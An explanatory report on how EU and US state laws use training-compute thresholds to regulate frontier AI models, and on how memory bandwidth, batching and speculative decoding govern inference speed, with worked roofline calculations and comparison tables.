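# Do training-compute thresholds miss the memory limits of deployed AI?

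## Training-compute thresholds and how a trained model runs

A training-compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. The arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. Developers of models above the threshold have duties that developers of models below it do not. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

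Training compute serves as a proxy for how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model might be, which is harder to measure. *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, describes compute as easy to count and hard to fake. The usual objection is that the count stops when training stops. A finished model runs for months or years, on chips whose speed often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, and the way people run it affects what it can do. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a study of ways to govern AI models in use, even rejects as false the claim that training compute determines capability among the most advanced models.

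### The threshold laws

The EU AI Act places basic duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, on providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), a model enters this upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. *Article 52* (European Commission) lets the provider argue in the same notification that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If that argument fails, *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find weaknesses. The provider must also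 assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

A model below 10^25 FLOP can end up with the same duties. Article 51 allows the Commission to classify a model by decision, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains this power as a way to reach models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. The criteria for such a decision are in Annex XIII, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

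- the number of parameters;
- the size or quality of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output;
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to;
- its reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact from 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

This list includes neither memory nor the computation spent on running the model. The closest criterion is the number of parameters, which largely determines how much memory a model occupies. An official worried about a small model that uses a lot of computation for each answer would have to argue from its benchmark results, autonomy or reach. EU law can still cover a powerful model below the training-compute threshold, though the Commission might not notice it in time.

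The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

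California uses its compute threshold to define which models its law covers, and neither developers nor officials can make exceptions. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). A model trained with half that much compute is outside the law however capable it is. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a more flexible provision that the legislature considered but abandoned, under which the attorney general would have reported to it on dangerous smaller developers. The enacted law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions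 by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

Every developer of a frontier model in California must publish a transparency report when it releases one. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law encourages but does not require incident reports for models below the compute threshold. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*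 (2025), a law firm's briefing, gives 1 January 2026 as the law's starting date.

New York and Illinois adopted California's definition almost word for word, along with the $500 million test. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A "frontier developer" is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so a company that only runs inference on another firm's model falls outside the definition.

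Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit applies only to large frontier developers, and neither it nor the safety framework begins until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, issued by President Biden in 2023, which required developers to report on models above that threshold. Ansari lists the order as revoked, but CSIS observes that it remains the reference point for most of the state bills. A June 2026 federal executive order set up only a voluntary arrangement for giving the government access to models before release.

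| Law | Line | Main consequences of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
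| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | As in California, with 72-hour incident reports and a disclosure statement | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | As in California, with a disclosure statement and a yearly outside audit | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |

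The tenfold difference between the thresholds greatly changes how many models they cover. Rijo reports that the research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025. For 10^26, CSIS found only three in Epoch AI's data as of May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS also puts around fifteen models between the two thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier count of 33. Epoch AI's figures are outside estimates, so the counts are best treated as rough.

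None of these laws counts inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer people, however many people use it. Ansari classifies both the EU threshold and Executive Order 14110 as not addressing it. The three state laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU's recital covers work meant to improve a model "prior to deployment" and gives synthetic data generation as an example, so a developer who runs one model to write training text for another has to count that computation.

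### What happens when a chatbot answers

Suppose someone types "Suggest a name for a grey cat" into a chatbot. Software first splits the sentence into about seven tokens, which are words or pieces of words, not counting the hidden instructions that most chatbots add. The tokens go to the model, which is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them with the input by multiplying and adding.

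Training set those numbers. The developer ran a huge amount of text through the model, compared its guess at each next token with the real one, and adjusted the parameters slightly each time to improve the guesses. Further rounds of training then taught it to follow instructions and solve problems. All this happened before the model received the question about the cat. Inference changes neither the parameters nor the training-compute total that the laws use.

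The model answers in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all seven tokens of the question together. For each token it computes intermediate results, known as keys and values, which the system stores in the KV cache to avoid computing them again. In the second phase, called decode, the model produces its reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The first token might be "Smoky", which the system adds to the text before the model runs again to find the next one. A ten-token reply therefore takes about ten passes through the model.

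Every pass needs the model's parameters, which are too numerous to stay inside the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. They are stored in memory next to it, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips built to supply data quickly. Capacity is how much this memory can hold, and it must have room for the parameters and the KV cache of every conversation in progress. If there is too little, the model does not fit, or only a few conversations do. Bandwidth is how much data the memory can deliver per second. A system with enough capacity but too little bandwidth produces tokens slowly.

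A small model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. Suppose it runs on a chip that can read 3,200 gigabytes per second from memory and perform 10^15 operations per second, about the level of a leading chip in 2023. Reading all the parameters once takes five thousandths of a second. The arithmetic for one token is roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 16 billion operations, which takes the chip only 16 millionths of a second. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time while the model is writing. Engineers call such a workload memory-bound. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed but the same memory would produce the answer hardly any sooner.

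A workload becomes compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic takes longer than reading memory, when the chip does enough arithmetic each time it reads the parameters. If the user pastes in a document of a thousand tokens, prefill handles them together, and the arithmetic takes about 16 thousandths of a second, while reading the parameters still takes five. Training is usually compute-bound too, because it pushes very large numbers of tokens through the model at once, so operations are a natural thing to count there. During decode, companies that run chatbots group many users' requests into a batch, so that one reading of the parameters yields the next token for every user. This works until the KV caches of all those conversations fill the memory or take too long to read.

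The amount of inference is also partly a choice. The user could switch the chatbot to a mode in which it writes a thousand tokens of reasoning before it answers. The model and its training compute would stay the same, but the reply would take about a hundred times as many passes. The extra passes would be wasted on naming a cat, but they can let the model solve a hard mathematics or programming problem that it would otherwise fail. This practice is called inference scaling, and Ansari notes that it sometimes costs about as much as a small training run.

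### The question

People tend to confuse three claims when they ask whether training-compute thresholds overlook something about running a model that matters for risk. The first is that the thresholds ignore memory. This is correct as a reading of the legal texts, with a partial exception for the parameter count that the EU may consider when it designates a model. The second is that the thresholds miss capable models, which depends on what models below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP turn out to be able to do. The third is that the thresholds miss those models *because* they ignore memory, and the case for adding memory to the legal triggers depends on this claim. It does not follow from the first two. A developer might keep a strong model under the compute threshold by using better data, better training methods or the outputs of a larger model, and a law that measured memory could miss the same model.

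## What a training-compute total counts and what it stands for

Cumulative training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a defence of the legal thresholds, gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second (312 × 10^12 FLOP/s). A week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach the EU threshold, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

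No instrument records the total. Developers estimate it, ideally before training starts, and they first have to decide which computation belongs in it.

### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the design of the model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training begins with the same step, known as the forward pass. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and this costs about twice as much. The sum is six operations per parameter per token:

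*training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, applies this formula to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. With about 15.6 trillion training tokens, the result is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the EU threshold and well below the one in the three US states.

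The other method starts from the hardware:

*training compute = number of chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation*

Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, according to the annex on counting in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers. Erben and colleagues put utilisation, the share of that peak that the chips achieve, at 20% to 60% for training language models. If utilisation was 40% and the run took 68 days, or 5.9 million seconds, the formula gives 16,384 × (5.9 × 10^6) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4, which is again about 3.8 × 10^25. The 40% and the 68 days are assumptions that make the two results agree, though 68 days is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues consider usual for a leading model.

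The two methods agree only roughly, with estimates differing by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models for which developers had published enough detail. Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both figures and use a mean of the two. The Commission lets providers choose a method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Every operation counts the same, however many bits of precision it uses.

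The memory a finished model needs can't be worked out from its training-compute total alone, because the total depends on both the size of the model and the amount of training data. For example, one small model in the Commission's annex has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for a total of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, for a total of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The second model has the higher total but takes up less than a sixth of the memory. The total is even less informative about memory for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, because the formula counts just those active parameters even though all of them have to be held in memory.

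Memory also affects the calculation through utilisation. Chips often wait for data during training, which is one reason they run far below their peak speed. Multiplying by utilisation removes the waiting time, so a run slowed by memory takes more chip-hours but has the same total FLOP.

Developers also save memory by doing extra arithmetic. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers may discard some and recompute them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The European Commission lets providers leave this recomputation out of the total.

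Long texts add arithmetic that the simple formula ignores, because a model relates each token to the earlier ones. About 5% of Llama 3.1 405B's training used texts of 131,000 tokens, and a detailed count that allows for this gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which differs from the simple formula's result by about 6%. When a provider argues that its model presents no systemic risk despite exceeding the EU threshold, the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's expected context length and use of tools. The Commission asks for this only after the training-compute total has brought the model to its attention.

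### What belongs in the total

Recital 111 counts work meant to improve a model before deployment, which leaves much to interpretation. Erben and colleagues would settle doubtful cases by counting any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a broader rule, that providers should generally count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

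| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, at any stage | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data that other models could also use | Does not count | Counts, including rejected samples |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Does not count | Does not count |
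| Training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the model learns from | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training several existing models that a developer combines into a mixture-of-experts model | Only the largest counts | All count |

The biggest practical difference concerns synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training. Erben and colleagues regard generating it as a kind of dataset preparation. They add that an auditor can hardly tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or how many drafts were rejected for each one accepted. They acknowledge that the recital instead supports counting the computation used to generate synthetic data. The Commission follows the recital. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computation for all 100.

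Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a second model of the same size on the best one trillion. Generating the text takes two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the selected text takes 6 × 10^23. The Commission's total for this stage is 2.6 × 10^24, more than four times the 6 × 10^23 that Erben and colleagues would count. If the developer made all the generated text public, the Commission's total would drop to 6 × 10^23 too, even though the second model would be the same.

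How teacher models are counted can matter even more. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. Training the teacher may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, but none of that counts toward the smaller model's total. The guidelines do count running the teacher to produce private training text, but this usually takes much less compute than training it did.

Later changes to a model count differently depending on who makes them. The Commission treats everything the original provider does after the main training run starts, including work after release, as part of the same model's life, so the provider has to keep adding to the total. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. If the company cannot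 find out or estimate the original total, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

This threshold is high, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach it. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of its R1 model's compute budget for the later training that taught the model to reason. That is about a quarter of the compute used for the rest. If a different company had done the same training on DeepSeek's base model, it would have stayed under the one-third threshold, even though the training greatly improved the model's reasoning.

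### Reinforcement learning and utilisation

DeepSeek's later training relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task, called rollouts. A checking program or another model scores the rollouts, and the training software then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

Erben and colleagues would count rollouts because they depend on the current state of the model. Their main example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP because the program searched through many possible continuations. Learning from the move took only about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only parameter updates would have left out more than 99% of the computation.

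The Commission's annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name. Its general rule appears to cover rollouts, the model's attempts at training tasks, since the model could not improve without them. The annex excludes the training of reward models and value functions, auxiliary models that help score the attempts. Erben and colleagues list training for reasoning among the open problems in measurement, because developers publish little about how they do it.

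For a language model, rollouts usually make up a much smaller share of the operations than they did for AlphaGo Zero. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six. If the model learns once from every token it writes, rollouts account for a quarter of the total. If the developer discards half the attempts before the update, the rollouts' share rises to 40%.

Rollouts take up a far larger share of the time. In *EfficientRollout*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed the first 20 steps of a reinforcement-learning run and found that rollouts took nearly 70% of the time on average. The model has to write them one token at a time, so the chips often wait for memory. At the start of each round, the system works on many attempts together, which can keep the arithmetic units busy. Once the shorter attempts finish and only a few long ones remain, loading the parameters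 takes up most of the time.

Rollouts can take a large share of the time but perform a small share of the operations. Suppose they take 70% of the time at 5% utilisation, and parameter updates take the other 30% at 40% utilisation. These utilisation figures are illustrative, because Kim and colleagues measured only the time. On these assumptions, rollouts use 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% of the operations the chips could have performed in the whole period, and updates use 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%. Rollouts therefore account for 3.5 out of 15.5, or about 23% of the FLOP.

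The average utilisation in this example is 15.5%. Because the hardware formula multiplies by utilisation, an estimator who assumed 40% throughout would overstate the total by a factor of 2.6. For 10,000 H100s running for 60 days, the estimate would be 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the correct 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly placing this stage of training above the EU threshold.

One of the Commission's examples may contain an error of this kind. The developer of a language model with one billion parameters reported 370,000 hours of H100 time, from which the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. By the parameter-based formula, the model would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach this total, three times as many as any other model in the annex. Perhaps the chips were much less busy than the Commission assumed, or the reported hours included other work. Comparing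 the two methods, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would have revealed the discrepancy.

Working around the memory limit can also change the count. Kim and colleagues speed up rollouts with speculative decoding, in which a compressed copy of the model drafts several tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass. The full model loads its parameters less often, which cut rollout time by up to 24.2% without reducing the final model's quality, but the method takes more arithmetic. According to their formulas, drafting and checking four tokens takes about as much arithmetic as writing nine tokens ordinarily, but yields at most five. A developer who used this method could end up with a higher total than one who trained an equally good model more slowly. The Commission's guidelines exempt recomputing activations, which also trades arithmetic for memory, but do not mention speculative decoding.

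Heim and Koessler would avoid most of these difficulties by counting only pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from a very large body of general data. They argue that the research linking compute to performance deals with pre-training, and that repeated measurement is impractical because other companies may fine-tune a model many times. They also considered later training too small to matter, since it usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. DeepSeek's 20% has since weakened this last argument.

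Adding later training to the total does not solve the underlying problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can match the effect of a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. If such an improvement adds only 1% to the operations, the total will barely change under any of these counting rules.

### A filter or a measure of risk

Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it as an initial filter, an inexpensive test that selects models for closer examination. They argue that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model. The results of that evaluation, rather than the number of operations, should then generally determine which safeguards the model needs.

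Much of their case is that a developer can estimate the total before training begins, when there is no model to test and there are no users to count. Outsiders can also check it to some extent, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, even without seeing the model. Because compute is expensive, a threshold mostly spares small firms. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts training compute will generally get a weaker model.

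Checking compute totals works better for pre-training than for reinforcement learning, where chip-hours are a poor measure of compute without reliable utilisation figures. The counting rules also weaken the claim about evasion, because a developer can lower its official total without necessarily making its model less capable, either by publishing its synthetic data or by training the model with a larger teacher model.

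Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab Cohere For AI, made the more basic objection in 2024 that the relationship between compute and capability is too uncertain to justify fixed thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper that draws on Hooker's essay, points out that better data, better model designs and improvements after pre-training can all raise performance with little or no extra training compute, and that risk also depends on how people use a model. Cohere develops language models, so it has a stake in their regulation. Its paper also stated that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds, but the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, from the same year, was already nearly four times the EU threshold.

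Some of Cohere's evidence concerns model size rather than training compute. For example, it notes that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. A small model can match a larger one's training compute if it is trained on more data, as the Commission's two examples show. But Llama-3 8B would have needed more than 22 times as much data as Falcon 180B to do so, so the comparison probably supports Hooker.

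Erben and colleagues report that, among 231 language models, those with more training compute were clearly better at predicting text. Compute also gives some indication of average performance over many tasks, but it is a poor guide to performance on any particular one. In one experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters raised its score on a test of school mathematics from 45% to 68% with extra training that used about 2% as much compute as the original training. This makes compute less useful to regulators, who often worry more about a particular ability, such as hacking, than about the average.

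The two sides are partly making different comparisons. Among models built in the same period with similar methods, those trained with more compute are usually more capable. Over several years, better methods let developers get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually corresponds to a higher level of capability. This doesn't imply that governments should keep lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that it may need to rise if models near it turn out to be fairly harmless, or if too many small companies cross it. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, review it twice a year, and use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That would keep attention on new capabilities but overlook older ones as they spread to cheaper models.

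Whether Hooker's objection rules out using the training-compute total depends on whether the total is meant to measure risk or to filter models for examination. A measure of risk has to rank models correctly. If a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP is safer than one trained with 2 × 10^25, training compute has failed as a measure, but it still works as a filter because the EU would examine both models. Catching a harmless model is also not a serious failure, as long as the evaluation is affordable and the provider can contest the result.

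A 10^25 FLOP threshold would fail if it covered too many harmless models for officials to examine properly. Erben and colleagues' predictions of how many models would exceed it by dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. A regulator with a few dozen specialists might be able to examine 25 models, but not 2,007.

The more dangerous failure is missing a risky model that nothing else catches. Cohere compares compute thresholds with the threshold for low birth weight, which it considers better founded. But that threshold is also a filter, since some babies below it are healthy and some above it are ill. It does little harm as long as doctors can still treat a sick baby of normal weight. Erben and colleagues make a similar argument in reply to Hooker, noting that the Commission can designate a dangerous model that is below the EU threshold. The three state laws have no similar way to cover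 a dangerous model below their thresholds.

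## When memory bandwidth limits a running model

A finished model's speed depends on the chips that run it and on how many requests they handle together. The compute used to train it does not determine that speed. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, estimate that Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That total is below the EU threshold, and it is the same whether the model writes 20 tokens a second or 2,000. Engineers estimate speed with the roofline model, a formula that compares the time a chip needs to read data with the time it needs to do arithmetic.

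### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, proposed the model for ordinary processors. It combines a processor's peak speed and memory bandwidth with a program's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations the program performs for each byte that moves to or from main memory. Intensity multiplied by bandwidth is the fastest rate at which memory can keep the arithmetic supplied. The program can't run faster than that, or faster than the processor's peak:

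*attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, arithmetic intensity × bandwidth)*

One AMD processor has a peak of 17.6 billion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 15 billion bytes per second. A program that performs half an operation per byte can reach at most 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 billion FLOP/s on it, less than half the peak. On a graph, this limit rises with the number of operations per byte until it reaches the peak, then stays flat, like the outline of a roof. The corner is called the ridge point and equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth, which is about 1.2 FLOP per byte for this processor. Programs below the ridge point are memory-bound, and those above it are compute-bound.

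AMD's next processor had just over four times the peak speed but the same peak bandwidth, which raised the ridge point to 4.4. A program with an intensity below 1 would gain nothing from the extra arithmetic speed. AI chips have since reached much higher ridge points.

The formula gives an upper limit on a program's speed. Williams and colleagues did not intend it to predict the actual speed, which can be far lower if, for example, the program requests its data in an inefficient order.

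### One user and a 70-billion-parameter model

Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its ridge point is 989 / 3.35, or about 295 FLOP per byte. Writing text for one user has an intensity of only about 1 FLOP per byte. *RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives this figure by dividing the roughly two operations per parameter that each token takes by the two bytes that each parameter takes up in 16-bit form.

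Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB in this form. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least two of them. If each chip holds half the parameters and both read at once, their combined bandwidth is 6.7 trillion bytes per second. The minimum times for one token are:

- reading the parameters: (140 × 10^9 bytes) / (6.7 × 10^12 bytes/s) = 20.9 milliseconds
- arithmetic: (140 × 10^9 FLOP) / (1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s) = 0.07 milliseconds

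The chips can read from memory and calculate at the same time, so the slower step, reading, limits the speed. One user gets at most about 48 tokens a second, and the arithmetic units are busy 0.3% of the time. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the user waits about three and a half minutes.

### Processing more tokens in each pass

Because one reading of the parameters serves a whole batch, 16 users need sixteen times the arithmetic of one user but no more reading of parameters. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, the arithmetic intensity in 16-bit form is therefore equal to the batch size, leaving the KV cache aside. The roofline formula gives these limits for Llama 3 70B on two H100s:

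| Batch size | Reading parameters | Arithmetic | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 0.07 ms | 48 | 48 |
| 16 | 20.9 ms | 1.1 ms | 770 | 48 |
| 64 | 20.9 ms | 4.5 ms | 3,060 | 48 |
| 295 | 20.9 ms | 20.9 ms | 14,100 | 48 |
| 590 | 20.9 ms | 41.8 ms | 14,100 | 24 |

In this idealised calculation, adding users doesn't slow anyone's text until the batch reaches about 295. Beyond that, the total rate of text generation stops rising, and each user's text arrives more slowly.

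Two H100s could not reach a batch of 295 with this model. They have only 20 GB left for KV caches, and Patel and Singh put the cache at 1.3 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens, so around 15 conversations would fit. An operator can add chips to make room, but the chips then have to read all those caches on every pass. At a batch of 295, the caches would add about 385 GB to the 140 GB of parameters and lower the intensity to roughly 80 FLOP per byte, so the system would still be memory-bound.

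Prefill handles the whole prompt in one pass, so its intensity is about equal to the number of tokens in the prompt. For this model, prefill is compute-bound above about 295 tokens. Prefill for the seven-token question about a name for a cat has an intensity of about 7, so the chips would spend nearly the whole pass waiting for data from memory.

Prefill and decode need such different things from hardware that some companies run them on separate groups of chips. DeepSeek uses groups of 32 H800s for prefill and groups of 144 for decode, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The H800 is a Chinese-market version of the H100.

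Speculative decoding, in which the full model checks several drafted tokens at once, also processes more tokens per pass. In *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator*, Gat, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2025) used the roofline formula to calculate how much time extra tokens add when an H100 runs a model with 8 billion parameters. Processing 16 tokens per user in a pass instead of one adds 0.4% to the time for one user and 6% for 16 users. With 32 tokens for each of 16 users, a pass processes 512 tokens and takes 1.9 times as long, because the arithmetic then takes longer than reading from memory.

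Batching and speculative decoding both use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, as *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025) points out, so a system that already has large batches should gain less from speculation. Most tests confirm this. *AgentSpec* (2026) reports that speculation made a coding program more than 2.5 times faster with one request at a time, but slowed the system down above 32 requests. If the model checks eight tokens for each request, a batch of 32 already puts 256 tokens through each pass, which brings it closer to the ridge point. *Speculative Decoding* (2026) found a gentler decline, with the speed-up for an 8-billion-parameter model falling from 1.73 times at a batch of 1 to 1.21 times at 128. *JS²* (2026) reports that under heavy load even drafting a single token can slow the system down. A more elaborate method, *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026),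 is almost five times faster on average than ordinary decoding, again with its biggest gains at small batches.

In Meta's *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), the gain from speculative decoding shrank as batch size increased for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, but grew for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper notes that with long contexts, reading the KV caches can keep even a large batch memory-bound, which leaves spare arithmetic capacity for speculation.

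### The same model on a different chip

Since the ridge point depends on the chip, the same work can be memory-bound on one chip and compute-bound on another. Ridge points differ greatly between the H800 and the H20-3e, both of which Nvidia designed for China under US export rules. The figures in the first three rows below come from *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026). The other rows apply the roofline formula to Llama 3 70B on two chips of each type, ignoring the KV cache.

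| | H800 | H20-3e |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 148 trillion FLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Ridge point | 295 FLOP per byte | 31 FLOP per byte |
| Fastest output for one user | 48 tokens/s | 69 tokens/s |
| Highest total output for all users | 14,100 tokens/s | 2,100 tokens/s |
| Fastest prefill of 1,000 tokens | 71 ms | 473 ms |

The H20-3e has less than a sixth of the H800's arithmetic speed, yet it could generate text up to 43% faster for a single user. It would also produce more total text at batch sizes up to about 44. At larger batch sizes the H800 produces more, and its maximum output is almost seven times the H20-3e's. Both chips run the same model, with the same training compute, and in principle it gives the same answers on either.

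Published ridge points also depend on the number format. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) gives 590 for the H100 and 74 for the ordinary H20, whose memory is slower than the H20-3e's. These figures assume 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips perform twice as fast as 16-bit. The same batch size is enough to reach the higher ridge point, because 8-bit parameters occupy half as many bytes and so double the intensity too. For a single user, the smaller format halves the time needed to read the parameters, which would raise the limit for Llama 3 70B on two H100s to about 96 tokens a second.

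Meng and Pan tested the effect of the ridge point on attention, the step in which a model uses the KV cache to relate a new token to earlier ones. DeepSeek's models keep a compressed cache and perform about 242 FLOP per byte on it. This is slightly below the H800's ridge point and nearly eight times the H20-3e's. Meng and Pan designed a variant that can instead use a larger cache with only 16 FLOP per byte. In their single-chip tests, the compressed cache was faster on the H800 and the larger cache was faster on the H20-3e, as the roofline model predicts.

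In a simulation that divided the work among eight chips, the larger cache was instead faster on both types of chip, because the chips could split it, whereas each needed a full copy of the compressed cache.

### Measured speed with one user

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested how closely real systems approach the bandwidth limit when they serve one user. The study covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, four Nvidia chips and four context lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory, which left 44. For each one, Chen timed 30 decode steps after a short warm-up and compared the median with the minimum time needed to read the 16-bit parameters and the KV cache. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B with the shortest context:

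| Chip | Bandwidth | Minimum time per token | Measured time per token | Share of the possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 51.2 ms | 63.2 ms | 81% |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 17.8 ms | 24.6 ms | 72% |
| A100 | 2,039 GB/s | 7.5 ms | 24.2 ms | 31% |
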